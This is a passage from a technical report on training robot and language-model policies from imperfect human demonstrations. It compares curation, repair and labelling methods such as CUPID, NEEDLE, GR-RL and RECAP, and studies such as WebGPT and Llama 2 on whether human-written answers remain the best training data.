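On Can, extra time removed only about a quarter of the gap, measured by the logarithm of the multiple, so the worse operators' recordings must have had other problems too. When Guo and colleagues pooled the last five saved versions, the success rates on Can were 93% and 69%. Robomimic's rates of 99% and 92% make the gap look much smaller than the one on Square, but they come from the best saved versions, and rates close to 100% leave little room for a difference.

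### Mixing operators

If demonstrators' errors average out, pooling more people should help. Guo and colleagues tested this by comparing mixed sets with what the groups' separate values predict. If a worse demonstration is worth 1/1.55 of a better one, the average demonstration in an equal mixture is worth

0.5 + 0.5/1.55 ≈ 0.82

of a better one. The mixture should then need 1/0.82, or 1.22, times as many demonstrations as a set from better operators only. It actually needed 13% more than that. To match 40 better demonstrations, a developer would need about 55 mixed ones instead of the predicted 49.

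This extra shortfall stayed between 13% and 14% at every time limit from 20 to 200 seconds, so it isn't simply another effect of late finishes. It also remained when training drew on each recording equally often, so it wasn't caused by giving longer recordings too much weight. With 100 demonstrations and 100 seconds, training on the mixture led to success in 47% of trials, compared with 52% for training on the worse operators' data alone.

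One explanation is that these operators differed consistently in speed. If one person lowers the nut quickly and another lowers it slowly from the same position, the policy is trained on two different actions for nearly the same input. More data won't cancel this difference, because it isn't random. Guo and colleagues consider their result consistent with this explanation, which comes from earlier work on speed differences between operators.

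When recordings are pooled, the results depend on more than the operators' skill. With 40 demonstrations on Square, policies trained on one of the two better operators did better on average than a policy trained on both. Combining a better operator with a worse one took about 32% more demonstrations than predicted for one pair, but about 20% fewer for another. These results count against the assumption that errors will average out, but they don't show that mixing people always hurts. On Can, mixing took 9% more demonstrations than predicted, and in a smaller test with another type of policy, the increase was too uncertain to distinguish from zero. All of these figures come from the same four operators.

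Success rose in all four cases where the researchers doubled a set of better operators' demonstrations by adding worse ones. But adding 40 worse demonstrations to 40 better ones helped only about as much as adding 18 better ones. A developer who already has worse demonstrations may as well use them. Paying for new ones is harder to justify, because they also take longer to record. On Square at the 25-second limit, hiring worse operators instead of better ones would save money only if they were paid less than a third as much per hour.

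### What a developer gains and loses by cutting data

*Learning from the Best* (Kulkarni, Dhar and Cui, 2026) explains why inconsistent demonstrations can limit a policy trained to minimise squared error. The average error depends on how far the policy is from the demonstrators' average action and how much the demonstrators vary around that average. Suppose one operator moves the arm 1 centimetre and another moves it 3 centimetres in the same situation. The best single prediction is 2 centimetres, which misses each of them by 1. Recording more demonstrations from the same people can't reduce the error caused by this variation.

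Curation can reduce it by dropping the less consistent recordings, but the policy then has fewer examples to learn from. If a developer keeps k demonstrations, the error is roughly

error(k) ≈ variation(k) + C · d / (kT),

where d measures the complexity of the policy, T is the length of a demonstration and C is a constant. Suppose half the demonstrations have a variation of 1 and the other half have a variation of 9, for an average of 5. Cutting the inconsistent half lowers the first term by 4 but doubles the second. This pays only if the second term was below 4 to begin with, and only if the remaining recordings still cover the situations that the robot will meet.

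### Scoring a demonstration by its effect

Agia, Sinha and colleagues (2025), in *CUPID*, count a demonstration as good if training on it makes the robot succeed more often. A developer could measure this by removing one demonstration, retraining the policy and running it again, but doing so for every demonstration would take far too long. CUPID estimates the answer with influence functions, which use a trained network's gradients to predict how its output would change if one training example counted slightly more. The method works as follows:

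1. Train a policy on all the demonstrations.
2. Run it 100 times in simulation or 25 times on a real robot, and label each trial +1 for success or −1 for failure.
3. Estimate how much each demonstration raised the probability of the actions the robot took in each trial.
4. Multiply these estimates by the trial's label and average them over the trials.
5. Remove the demonstrations with the lowest scores and train a new policy.

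Suppose there are two trials, one success and one failure. If a demonstration has an influence of 3 on the actions in the success and 1 on those in the failure, it scores (3 − 1)/2 = 1. A second demonstration, with influences of 1 and 4, scores −1.5, so it is the better one to cut. Nobody has to watch the demonstrations, but a person or a sensor has to determine whether each trial succeeded.

On a real robot that had to tie rope in a figure of eight, CUPID improved the success rate by 38%, averaged over removing old demonstrations and choosing new ones. In two other real tasks, the demonstrations it removed were not mistakes. In one, the robot had to tuck a recycling bin under a shelf-like receptacle. In two thirds of the demonstrations, people slid the bin into place, and in the rest they picked it up first. The researchers then redistributed the weight inside the bin so that sliding no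 longer worked. The original policy always slid the bin and failed every time, while policies trained on CUPID's choices succeeded in 84% to 88% of trials.

The other task was to pull a book from a shelf. A horizontal pull was right unless another book lay on top, but the demonstrations showed horizontal pulls more often in front of a white background. The original policy learned to rely on the background and succeeded in 11 of 25 trials (44%). After CUPID removed many of the misleading examples, the policy succeeded in 21 of 25 (84%). Whether a demonstration helps can therefore depend on where the robot will work and what else is in the data. Someone who sees only that recording can't know either, whereas CUPID used trials run under the test conditions.

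Robomimic's operator labels were also an imperfect guide to which demonstrations to train on. DemInf, an earlier method that looks for diverse but predictable movements, selected more demonstrations from skilled operators than CUPID did, but policies trained on CUPID's choices performed as well or better. A version of CUPID that also penalised erratic demonstrations did best on the simulated tasks, and in three of five comparisons it beat selection by the operators' true skill labels. On the bin and book tasks, however, the same penalty made CUPID keep the wrong demonstrations.

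Curation didn't always help. On Square, removing almost any demonstration made the policy worse. On Lift, where the arm only picks up a cube, about 15% of the data was enough for the best result, so most recordings were merely redundant. The largest simulated gains came on Transport, in which two arms pass a hammer between them. Agia and colleagues suggest that curation may help most on complex tasks that need precision, but Square also needs precision, so this doesn't fully explain the pattern. CUPID also scores each demonstration separately, without accounting for how they interact, and the developer must choose how many to remove.

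### Looking like a success

Demo-SCORE, the method in *Curating Demonstrations using Online Experience* (2025), also starts by running a policy trained on all the data. It then trains a small classifier to distinguish successful trials from failed ones and removes the demonstrations that the classifier associates with failure. Because this favours demonstrations that resemble the robot's own successes, it can exclude a manoeuvre that works for a skilled person but that the robot can't reproduce reliably.

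Resemblance doesn't always identify the cause of a failure. In the comparison by Agia and colleagues, Demo-SCORE helped relatively little on the simulated tasks, where successful and failed trials pass through similar situations. In the book task, it seems to have singled out the book on top, which was present in the failures, instead of the white background that caused the wrong pull. It couldn't run at all on the bin task because there were no successful trials to learn from.

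These results come from a competing team, which *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) explains wrote its own version of Demo-SCORE from the published description. On the real robot, the team used 25 trials of a single saved policy, although the original design uses several saved policies. The original might do better with more trials.

Lee, Min and colleagues (2026), in *Quality over Quantity*, let a person set the standard directly by providing a few successful demonstrations, usually ten. A training demonstration is good if learning from it would make the policy better at predicting those examples. The method compares gradients, which show how training on an action would change the network. Each recorded action gets the score

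score(s, a) = max g(s′, a′) · g(s, a),

where g is the gradient scaled to length 1, and the maximum runs over all the actions in the chosen examples. If two actions push the network in the same direction, the product is close to 1. Taking the maximum means that a grasp has to match only another grasp, and doesn't lose points for being unlike a reach. The developer then averages the scores over each demonstration and keeps the highest.

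One test of a method for filtering recorded actions used a robomimic dataset in which an operator placed a can correctly 100 times and threw it out of the bin 100 times. Of the actions the method kept, 99.4% came from successful demonstrations. The resulting policy succeeded in 99.2% of trials, compared with 76.0% for the best competing selection method. On a real robot picking up a banana, the success rates were 86.7% and 56.7%.

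These tests were favourable to the method because the failures were obvious and Lee and colleagues set the number of demonstrations to keep by counting the true successes. A developer with unlabelled recordings wouldn't have that number, and keeping too few demonstrations hurt performance because the policy was trained on too little variety. The method also depends on the person's ten examples. If they all contain a habit that the other demonstrators share, actions with that habit will score well.

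When no trusted examples are available, Lee and colleagues use the robot's own trials. For a cabinet-opening task, they took 5 successes and 15 failures and subtracted points from demonstrations that resembled the failures. The policy trained on the selected data again did better than one trained on all the data.

### Smooth movements

Kulkarni and colleagues score demonstrations for quality with a formula chosen in advance, without training a policy or running the robot. They argue, based on studies of human movement, that skilled people move smoothly, while hesitation and tremor add rapid changes in speed.

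Two scores measure how smooth a demonstration is. Spectral arc length (SAL) breaks the arm's speed over time into frequencies and penalises movements with a lot of high-frequency content. Trajectory-envelope distance (TED) draws a smooth curve through the recorded path and measures how far the recording departs from it. TED treats the stretches before and after a grasp separately, so it doesn't penalise the sudden change when the gripper touches something. The table compares the success rates of policies trained on only the smoothest demonstrations with those of policies trained on all of them.

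| Task | Demonstrations kept | All data | Chosen by TED | Chosen by SAL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transport, six operators | 50 of 300 | 39% | 46% | 55% |
| Square, six operators | 50 of 300 | 76% | 75% | 72% |
| Square, better operators | 50 of 100 | 78% | 82% | 82% |
| Tool Hang, one skilled operator | 100 of 200 | 63% | 58% | 71% |
| Push Block, real robot | 100 of 200 | 68% | 88% | 84% |
| Pick and Place, real robot | 40 of 80 | 76% | 76% | 68% |

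The gains on Transport and Push Block are large, but each real-robot figure comes from only 25 trials, so the rise from 68% to 88% is a rise from 17 successes to 22. Random subsets of the same size averaged 59% on Push Block, so the smaller dataset alone probably didn't cause the gain there. On Tool Hang, in which the arm assembles a frame and hangs a wrench on it, one score helped and the other hurt, and a developer wouldn't know beforehand which to use.

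Filtering the full Square dataset didn't raise the success rate, but the policy trained on 50 demonstrations reached 75% success about ten times sooner than the policy trained on all 300. This doesn't fit easily with Agia and colleagues' finding that removing almost any Square demonstration did harm. The two teams used different networks and started from different amounts of data, so how many demonstrations a developer can safely cut probably depends on the training method as well as the task.

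Kulkarni and colleagues acknowledge that a smooth movement can still be a poor one. An operator can smoothly put a cup on the wrong shelf, so they assume that someone has already removed failed demonstrations. Filtering for smoothness might also discard the small corrections that helped the robot in the pen-cap experiments.

### Repairing demonstrations

A discarded recording may still contain something useful, such as a good grasp before a failed placement, so some methods try to correct flawed demonstrations. In *Restoring Noisy Demonstration for Imitation Learning with Diffusion Models*, Chen, Yong and Sun (2025) look for unusual values among the recorded situations and actions. They then train a network on the rest and use it to replace each suspect action with one that fits the situation, or each suspect situation with one that fits the action.

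In a simulated picking task, the method raised the success rate from 44% to 91%. But the demonstrations came from trained artificial agents, and the researchers added random noise to 20% of the values. The method also treats the most typical half of the data as clean, so it would probably miss an error that most demonstrators share.

Ren, Hou and Song (2026), in *Needlework*, published in October 2026, work with errors that people actually made. Their method, NEEDLE, joins good parts of different recordings. One person folding a sweater might handle the sleeves well and fumble the bottom, while another does the opposite. The method looks for three kinds of connection: a shortcut past a detour within one demonstration, a move from one successful demonstration to a quicker ending in another, and a move from a failed attempt into a successful one. It then works as follows:

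1. Find two recorded moments that would be worth connecting.
2. Have a network propose short sequences of arm movements, called bridges, that lead from one moment to the other.
3. Have another network, the verifier, predict whether each bridge would reach its target, and after how many steps.
4. Keep the shortest route that passes, and train the policy on the bridges together with all the original recordings.

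Both networks learn from short stretches of the recordings, which show what movements led from one camera image to another. Even a failed demonstration is a correct example of how the arm got from one position to the next. Between successful demonstrations, a bridge has to save time:

steps saved = steps left in the original − (steps in the bridge + steps left after the target).

If an operator would take 60 more steps to fumble a cup onto the shelf, and an 8-step bridge leads to a moment in another recording with 30 steps left, taking the bridge saves 60 − (8 + 30) = 22 steps. A good demonstration here is one that succeeds quickly. People or sensors only label whether each recording succeeded.

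On a real two-armed robot, NEEDLE raised the success rate by 24 percentage points for folding sweaters and 18 for putting dishes in a rack, compared with the strongest competing method on each task. Each figure comes from 50 trials. The policies trained with competing methods often failed by repeating a clumsy movement from the demonstrations, such as folding and unfolding the same sleeve. On robomimic's Can, Square and Transport tasks, the average gain over ordinary cloning was 8.4 points.

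On Transport, the policy succeeded in 53% of trials with verified bridges, but in only 20% with the same number of unverified ones. Even so, only 61% to 78% of the bridges the verifier accepted in simulation ended within 5 centimetres of their target. Keeping the original recordings probably limits the damage from bad bridges. In most tests, removing this and related safeguards lowered the success rate.

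NEEDLE had little to repair when the demonstrations were already close to ideal. On three simulated tasks of this kind, the success rate rose from 62% to 63% on one, rose from 51% to 55% on another, and did not rise on the third. NEEDLE may also have trouble correcting a habit that all the demonstrators share, because the network that proposes bridges learns movement from the same recordings.

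## Robots that score their demonstrations and then practise

The methods in the previous section mostly choose or repair recordings before training the final policy. Two systems from late 2025 also let the robot learn from its own practice afterwards. Both start from a vision-language-action model, a large network that turns camera images and a written instruction into arm movements. GR-RL, from ByteDance, cuts bad stretches out of the demonstrations before training the model to copy them, while RECAP, from the robotics company Physical Intelligence, keeps the bad stretches and labels them.

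### Lacing a shoe with GR-RL

Li, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *GR-RL*, taught a two-armed robot to lace a shoe, which takes millimetre precision. An attempt counts as a success only if the lace goes through the correct eyelet and ends up lying on the table. Even experienced operators miss the hole, hesitate and try again. The team thought that labelling every bad stretch by hand would be difficult and subjective, so annotators mark only the moments when an operator had to retry. The method then works as follows:

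1. The computer cuts each recording off at every marked moment and treats the part before it as a failed attempt. A successful recording with retries at 10 and 25 seconds therefore supplies one success and two failures.
2. A critic, which is a network that estimates how well the task is going, learns from these successes and failures to give each moment a progress score between 0 and 1.
3. The computer scores all the recordings. Each training example pairs a situation with the short run of actions that followed. If progress falls by more than a set threshold during that run, the computer drops the example.
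4. The policy learns by behaviour cloning from the remaining examples and from mirrored copies of them.
5. The robot practises, and reinforcement learning adjusts its behaviour according to which attempts succeed.

Suppose progress is 0.6 as the lace approaches the eyelet and falls to 0.4 when the lace misses. With a threshold of 0.1, the computer drops the examples that cover the miss and keeps the successful second try.

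Some apparent setbacks are useful, as an operator may put the lace down to grip it closer to the tip. In one recording, the critic's score jumped when this happened. The score from a simpler critic, trained to predict what fraction of the recording had passed, barely changed at the release and was also less sensitive to near misses. This comparison rests on a few example recordings, since Li and colleagues didn't train a policy with each critic.

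The filter probably misses hesitation. While an operator hovers over the eyelet, progress stays roughly level, so no drop triggers a cut. A habit that most operators share would also pass the filter if it doesn't make success less likely.

To mirror the data, the computer flips the images, swaps the two wrist cameras, reflects the arm movements and changes "left" to "right" in the instruction. During practice, random changes to the arm's position would hardly ever thread a lace. The policy produces each movement from random numbers, so the team trained a small extra network to choose numbers that lead to success. This keeps the robot close to movements it has already learned. The success rate fell at first, then rose, and its moving average passed 90%, but the version the team finally tested scored 83.3%.

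| Training | Success rate | Share of remaining failures removed |
|---|---|---|
| Copying everything | 45.7% | – |
| Copying after filtering | 61.6% | 29% |
| Adding mirrored data | 72.7% | 29% |
| Adding practice | 83.3% | 39% |

Only the 15.9 points from filtering come from treating the demonstrations as fallible. Mirroring adds a mirrored copy of each remaining demonstration, including any mistakes the filter missed. Practice could have helped even if every demonstration had been perfect, because its main purpose was to correct a mismatch between training and use. Control software smooths the policy's movements before the arms carry them out, so the robot never does exactly what it learned. Li and colleagues left the human demonstrations out of the practice data because of this mismatch.

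Filtering greatly reduced failures at the threading step, where operators probably made most of their mistakes. This supports the idea that filtering worked by removing those mistakes. But the team didn't try removing the same amount of data at random. They also tested each change only on top of the earlier ones, so filtering might have added less if mirroring had come first.

### How RECAP scores an action

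RECAP also uses a learned critic, but it trains the policy on good and bad actions together. Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025), in *π*0.6*, describe a cycle of four steps:

1. The robot attempts the task. A person labels each attempt as a success or a failure, and an operator sometimes takes over to correct a mistake, as in the variant of DAgger described earlier.
2. A value function learns from all the data so far to predict how many steps remain until success.
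3. The computer uses these predictions to estimate whether each action helped, and labels it "positive" or "negative".
4. The policy trains on all the data, with the label as an extra input.

When the robot works on its own, it always receives the label "positive", which prompts it to take the kind of action that helped in the past.

Each step costs 1 point, and a failed attempt ends with a large penalty. For an attempt that will succeed, the value V of a situation is therefore minus the number of steps left. The advantage of an action is

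A = rewards over the next N steps + V(situation N steps later) − V(situation now).

After pretraining, N is 50, or one second of movement. Suppose the value function predicts that the robot needs another 300 steps to put a cup on the shelf, so V is −300. If it predicts 230 more after the next 50 steps, the advantage is −50 − 230 + 300 = 20, because the arm did 70 steps' worth of work in 50. If the gripper fumbles and 320 steps remain, the advantage is −70. If the arm hovers and 300 steps still remain, the advantage is −50. RECAP therefore gives a low score to hesitation that GR-RL's filter probably keeps.

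Amin and colleagues label an action positive if its advantage is above a threshold, which they set separately for each task. They usually set it so that about 40% of the robot's practice data was positive. For folding T-shirts and shorts, which the robot already did reliably but slowly, they made only about 10% positive. A negative label therefore means that other actions helped more, not necessarily that the action was a mistake.

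Before practising any particular task, the model trains on tens of thousands of hours of demonstrations from many tasks and robots. At this stage, RECAP's threshold labels only about 30% of the demonstration data as positive, so the method treats most of what people did as something the robot should be able to improve on.

The policy's training loss has two parts:

loss = −log π(action | situation) − α log π(action | situation, label).

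Each part is the behaviour cloning loss from earlier in the report. One trains the policy to reproduce what people and robots did in each situation, and the other does the same but also gives the policy the positive or negative label. The number α sets the balance between them. In practice, the team hides the label 30% of the time instead of tuning α, and uses a related loss for continuous arm movements.

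### Keeping bad data or discarding it

Suppose that in one situation 40 recorded actions hold the cup upright and 60 tip it, so a majority vote would choose the wrong action. Suppose also that the value function gives a positive label to 36 of the 40 good actions and 6 of the 60 bad ones. When asked for a positive action, the policy holds the cup upright with probability

36 / (36 + 6) ≈ 0.86.

The good action wins even though most of the recordings are wrong.

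A policy trained on only the 42 positive actions would also hold the cup upright 86% of the time. With unlimited data, then, asking for positive actions gives the same result as discarding the negative ones. Keeping the negative actions may still help when data is limited, because a failed attempt can teach the network how the arm moves and what the objects look like.

Keeping both kinds also makes it possible to exaggerate the difference between them. The developer can give each action a weight of

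π(a) × (π(a | positive) / π(a))^β,

and rescale the weights to add up to 1. In the example, β = 1 gives 86% and β = 2 gives 98%. Amin and colleagues found that high values can make the robot move too aggressively, so they relied mainly on the threshold.

They compared RECAP with advantage-weighted regression, which copies every action but gives those with a low advantage much less weight. Trained on the same robot data for folding T-shirts and shorts, the weighted method had a reasonable success rate, but the robot was slower. PPO, a standard reinforcement learning method, also achieved far fewer successful folds per hour than RECAP. The comparison doesn't cleanly test whether to keep bad data or discard it, because the weighted method started from a model that hadn't learned to use the labels in pretraining. Li and colleagues got a large gain by discarding bad stretches, but didn't try labelling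 them.

*RePO-VLA* (Liufu, Guo et al., 2026) tested the effect of labels more directly. It trained two towel-folding policies on the same mixture of successes, failures and recoveries, but only one had labels for how good each action was. The policy without labels succeeded 20% of the time, compared with 40% for copying successful demonstrations alone. The policy with labels succeeded 70% of the time, so the mixed data helped only when it was labelled. When a person disturbed the robot's work, the two policies again succeeded 20% and 70% of the time.

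The size of that difference is uncertain because the study's main real-robot tests used only ten trials per task. The label evidently separated good actions from bad ones only in part. In a separate test with 30 trials per setting, the labelled policy folded the towel 22 times when asked for good actions and 14 times when asked for bad ones.

Discarding failures can still work better. In *Meituan-Robotics-0* (2026), a team at the Chinese company Meituan built its own version of RECAP for plugging in an Ethernet cable. The team trained the value function on failed attempts but left them out of the policy's training, because the robot did better that way. Overall, there is strong evidence that unlabelled bad data does harm, but it doesn't settle whether developers should label that data or remove it.

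### Laundry, coffee and boxes

Amin and colleagues measured the robot's success rate and its successes per hour. The table compares the final policy with the same model after fine-tuning on demonstrations but before any practice.

| Task | Practice data | Successes per hour | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fold T-shirts and shorts | Two rounds of 300 attempts, without corrections | Up by 50% | Already near its maximum, and above 90% after one round |
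| Fold varied laundry, tested on button-up shirts | 450 attempts, plus 287 with corrections | More than doubled | Failures roughly halved, but success below 90% |
| Make a double espresso | 414 attempts, plus 429 with corrections | More than doubled | Failures roughly halved, success above 90% |
| Assemble, label and stack boxes | Two rounds of 600 attempts, plus 360 with corrections | Doubled, after a fall in the first round | About 90% for folding and for labelling, with more failures at stacking |

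Most of the remaining failures on boxes happened because the robot ran out of time. The limit was 600 seconds for a box and 200 for an espresso.

These gains come mainly from practice and corrections, so they don't measure the benefit of treating the demonstrations as fallible. A more direct comparison is between two models fine-tuned on a task's demonstrations, before either had practised. The one that had learned from positive and negative labels in pretraining did better than the one that had copied its pretraining data. This suggests that scoring people's actions helped even before practice, though practice also brought a large improvement.

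In another test, the robot had to fold a T-shirt with the collar facing up, starting from a position that often made the earlier policy fail. After two rounds of practice, it succeeded 97% of the time. The main text attributes this to reinforcement learning without any human corrections, but the appendix lists 658 episodes with corrections for the same experiment, so it is unclear whether practice alone fixed the problem.

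### What RECAP still takes on trust

RECAP labels every human correction positive, whatever the value function predicts. Amin and colleagues call this reasonable if experts "always provide good corrective actions". Yet they write that taking over from a moving robot is disruptive, and that even experts can't guarantee corrections of consistent quality. If an operator rescues a slipping cup and then lets go of it too early, RECAP labels both actions positive. If most operators let go too early, their corrections will teach the robot to do the same in the situations where it most needs help.

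When the team first fine-tunes the model on a new task, it also labels all the demonstrations positive, which makes this stage ordinary behaviour cloning. The team found that this worked slightly better than letting the value function label them, but doesn't say why. The demonstrations may have been good enough, or the value function may not have been accurate enough on the new task to rank them. In later rounds, the value function labels everything except the corrections, so the written procedure allows it to label the original demonstrations negative once the robot has some experience.

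RECAP also relies on people to label attempts as successes or failures. Each label combines several quality ratings, but if the raters share an error of the kinds discussed earlier, it becomes part of the value function.

The result for task demonstrations partly supports the copying view. When the demonstrations are good and the developer cannot reliably rank them, copying them all can be the best way to start. Every later round of RECAP also trains the policy by imitation, though the robot then imitates its own best attempts as well as people's.

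The case for relying on demonstrations alone is weaker. Good demonstrations of folding T-shirts and shorts produced a policy that usually succeeded but was slow, and practice made it faster. As the robot approached the operators' own speed, they had trouble correcting it, so the team used no corrections for that task. The demonstrations gave the robot a sound starting point, but improving on them required evidence about which attempts had gone better. RECAP still finds better attempts largely by chance or with human help, because it has no deliberate way of trying something new.

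### Critics in the systems of 2026

The Meituan system relies on a person to find the mistake. When the robot is about to fail, the operator pauses it, chooses an earlier moment in the recording, sends the arms back to where they were at that point and takes control from there. The abandoned stretch becomes a negative example and the new one a positive, so the system needs no value function. Its policy learns from both, and during use the computer steers the robot towards the positive examples and away from the negative ones.

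On Ethernet insertion, this method succeeded in 70% of 30 trials, compared with 60% for the team's version of RECAP, a difference of only three successes. The gap was wider in average progress through the three parts of the task (grasping the cable, passing it to the other arm and plugging it in). *Meituan-Robotics-0* reports 0.90 for the new method and 0.67 for RECAP. The operator has to judge when things started to go wrong, and going back too far would label good actions negative. The method also labels every demonstration and every correction positive.

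In RePO-VLA, a model scores the failed attempts. It compares video of each failure with successful attempts at the same task, and the computer then reduces the score as the failure goes on:

label = similarity to success × (1 − t/T)³,

where t is the current step and T is the length of the attempt. Halfway through, the last factor is one eighth. A good approach to the towel therefore keeps some credit, while the final fumble gets almost none. The model has no say over successful demonstrations and recoveries, which automatically receive the top label of 1. The stretch that led to a recovery gets 0.

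With a small amount of recovery data, this system scored 30% under disturbance across four tasks, while a simpler policy that copied only demonstrations and corrections scored 37.5%. Liufu and colleagues think the system had too few examples of failure and recovery to learn from. With twice the recovery data, it did about as well on two tasks as a reproduction of RECAP's labelling method. It scored 70% in normal conditions and 65% under disturbance, compared with 75% and 60% for the reproduction.

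*ExToken* (Kong, Qing and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that sorts demonstrations into groups of similar behaviour, such as straightening a garment before folding it or smoothing it afterwards. During practice, the robot tries behaviour from different groups and learns which kind suits each starting position, so the system doesn't need to decide beforehand which demonstrations are good. It folded clothes in 95% of trials, compared with 90% for similar practice without the groups and 75% for copying the demonstrations. Each method had 20 trials, so the difference between 95% and 90% is one success.

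*Language-Critique Imitation Learning from Suboptimal Demonstrations* (Yang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) replaces the single score with a written critique of how far the task has progressed, whether the action was good and how the robot should move. A program with hand-written rules produces these critiques by measuring things like the distance to an object and whether the gripper is closed, then picking suitable phrases. A small language model learns to reproduce the program's output from both good and bad demonstrations, and serves as the critic during training.

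The policy learns from a separate set of trusted expert demonstrations. On top of the usual copying loss, it pays an extra loss of

max(0, critic's loss for the policy's action − critic's loss for the expert's action).

Both losses measure how badly an action fits the critique of what the expert did. If the expert lowered a lid straight onto a box, the critique might be that the movement was good and should continue downwards. A policy that pushes the lid sideways makes that critique less likely, which raises the policy's loss. The extra loss reaches zero once the policy's action fits the critique as well as the expert's does, so it doesn't train the policy to do better than the expert. The expert demonstrations remain a target, and only the other recordings are used as evidence of what to avoid.

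All the tests took place in simulation. When a robot had to put a lid on a box, critiques raised the success rate from 54.8% with plain copying to 80.4%. Reducing each critique to a single score gave 63.6%, but replacing the sentences with simple categories for the same three questions gave 82.0%. On this task, then, the benefit came from keeping the questions separate, not from using sentences. On a harder task, pushing two blocks, sentences did better than categories (47.2% against 40.4%).

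A general-purpose model was a poor substitute for the hand-written rules. When Yang and colleagues had OpenAI's o4-mini write the critiques for the lid task, the success rate was 55.2%, about the same as for plain copying. Its advice on how to move agreed with the program's only 19% of the time.

The team also tried replacing the trusted set with stretches that looked expert according to the program's own labels. When only a third of the selected lid data came from the expert, critiques raised the success rate from 50.0% to 71.3%. On a sweeping task where 84% of the selected data came from the expert, plain copying succeeded 94.7% of the time, compared with 88.0% with critiques.

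## Human-written answers in language model training

A human demonstration and a language model's attempt are both text, so a judge can choose between them without knowing who wrote which. Since 2020, several teams have used such comparisons to test whether human-written answers are still the best training data.

### Summaries of Reddit posts

People who write long Reddit posts often add a one- or two-sentence summary marked "TL;DR" ("too long; didn't read"). *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) used these summaries as demonstrations. The OpenAI team kept 123,169 posts with summaries of 24 to 48 tokens and fine-tuned models to reproduce most of the summaries. Paid labellers then compared pairs of summaries of the same post, some written by models and some by the original posters. The team trained a reward model on 64,832 of these comparisons,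 then used reinforcement learning to train the summarization models to produce summaries that the reward model scored highly.

The reward for a summary y of a post x was

R(x, y) = r(x, y) − β log[π(y | x) / π_copy(y | x)],

where r is the reward model's score, π is the policy in training and π_copy is the model that had learned to copy the posters. If β is 0.1 and training makes some summary 100 times more likely than the copying model would, the penalty is 0.1 × ln 100, or about 0.46. The demonstrations therefore gave the policy its starting point and kept it close to the kind of text the reward model had learned to score. The labellers' choices determined which summaries counted as good.

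Labellers preferred summaries from a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained on human feedback to the posters' own summaries 61% of the time. They preferred those from a model ten times larger, trained only to imitate the posters' summaries, 43% of the time. The feedback models wrote longer summaries, which explained part of their success, but after a correction for length, labellers still preferred a 6.7-billion-parameter feedback model's summaries to the posters' about 65% of the time. They gave a perfect score of 7 out of 7 to 45% of that model's summaries, 23% of the posters' and 20% of those from an imitation model of the same size.

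The copying models always chose the most probable next token, a kind of voting that helped the chess networks described earlier. Their summaries still lost to the posters' summaries more often than they won. Voting works well when there is one best move, but a post has many good summaries, and choosing the most common word at each point doesn't necessarily produce one of them.

The posters were also writing for readers who had the whole post in front of them, while the study defined a good summary as one that informs someone who can read nothing else. In one example, a young man asks for tips before his first date, and his own summary says that he is terrified and wants to know what to bring. The model's summary adds that the pair will be cycling to the beach. The feedback models improved most over copying in this kind of coverage, so the labellers were partly correcting a difference in purpose.

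The labellers were fallible too. They agreed with the researchers on 77% of a sample of comparisons, and the researchers agreed with each other on 73%. If one summary in each pair is better and the researchers' mistakes are independent, 73% agreement means that each researcher picks the better one about 84% of the time, because 0.84² + 0.16² ≈ 0.73. The labellers' comparisons were still accurate enough for the reward model to learn something the demonstrations didn't contain.

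The team had another reason to distrust reference summaries. In a standard collection of news articles, labellers preferred the first three sentences of the article to the human-written summary that came with it. The researchers checked some of these choices and generally agreed with them.

### WebGPT against its own demonstrators

Casual Reddit summaries may be easy to beat. *WebGPT* (Nakano, Hilton and colleagues, 2021) set a harder test, because its demonstrators and judges worked from very similar instructions. The OpenAI team fine-tuned GPT-3 to answer questions using a text-only web browser, where it could search, follow links, scroll, and quote passages to support its answers. A model that has only read ordinary text doesn't know the format of these commands, so the team needed human demonstrations and collected about 6,000. They also collected about 21,500 comparisons between pairs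 of model-written answers.

The best system generated 64 answers to each question and used a reward model to pick one. Judges preferred the chosen answer to the demonstrators' answers 56% of the time, counting ties as half. They preferred it to the most upvoted Reddit answer 69% of the time and to a single answer from the plain clone 68% of the time. Reinforcement learning on the same reward helped less, with judges preferring the resulting model's answers to the clone's 58% of the time.

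Nakano and colleagues took the 56% win rate against the demonstrators as a sign that human feedback was essential, but they noted that a copying model might also pass 50% if it was less erratic than the people it copied. Their other figures make this unlikely. The odds of beating the clone were 68:32, or about 2.1, and the odds of beating the demonstrators were 56:44, or about 1.3. If the Bradley-Terry formula from earlier holds here, the clone's odds against the demonstrators were 1.3 divided by 2.1, so it would win about 37% of the time. This rough estimate suggests that the clone was worse than the demonstrators and that choosing among its answers raised the win rate above 50%.

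The demonstrators, of course, wrote one answer each. A person who wrote 64 and kept the best might also have won.

Each answer came with the passages it relied on, which helped judges check the facts. The comparison with Reddit is weaker evidence for two reasons. The team removed the references from the model's answers to make them look like the Reddit answers, so judges could no longer check them easily. Many questions on that forum also attract only a few careless replies.

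### Llama 2 stops at 27,540

When Meta built its Llama 2 chat models, the team set aside millions of demonstrations from outside sources because many were poor or too alike, and paid for a smaller, better set instead (Touvron, Martin and colleagues, *LLAMA 2*, 2023). The team compares this choice to LIMA's. Results improved notably, but they also varied markedly depending on which company supplied the writers.

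Touvron and colleagues then compared 180 of the human-written answers with answers from the model trained on them, and were surprised to find that the model's were often competitive. They stopped at 27,540 written examples and shifted their effort to comparisons between answers, collecting more than 1.4 million. The check was small and informal, and they give no win rate for it, so it supports their budget decision better than it supports a claim that the model wrote as well as people.

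They argue that copying human answers has two limits. Even skilled annotators vary a lot, so a model that copies them learns their worst answers too, and its performance "is capped by the writing abilities of the most skilled annotators". They argue that judging avoids both limits, because people disagree less when they compare two answers than when they write their own, and can recognise writing better than theirs, much as somebody who can't paint can still criticise a painting.

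The first part follows from the copying loss. The second part isn't strictly true, because a model that takes the most common choice sometimes beats its best demonstrator, as two of the chess networks did. In practice, a model trained on thousands of answers by many people will probably write worse answers than the best of those people.

The claim about agreement holds mainly for clear cases. Meta's annotators rated how much better their chosen answer was. Meta's helpfulness reward model predicted 81% of their choices when they rated one answer significantly better, but only 55% when they rated the difference negligible or were unsure. Developers therefore learn very little from comparing two answers of similar quality.

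After the team stopped collecting human answers, it returned to training the model by imitation, this time on its own answers. For each request, the model wrote several answers, the reward model chose the best, and the model trained on it as the "new gold standard". The first four rounds used only this method. The third version, which had learned only from the previous version's answers, became worse at rhyming poems. Adding the best answers from all earlier rounds solved the problem.

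### Gold or gilded translations

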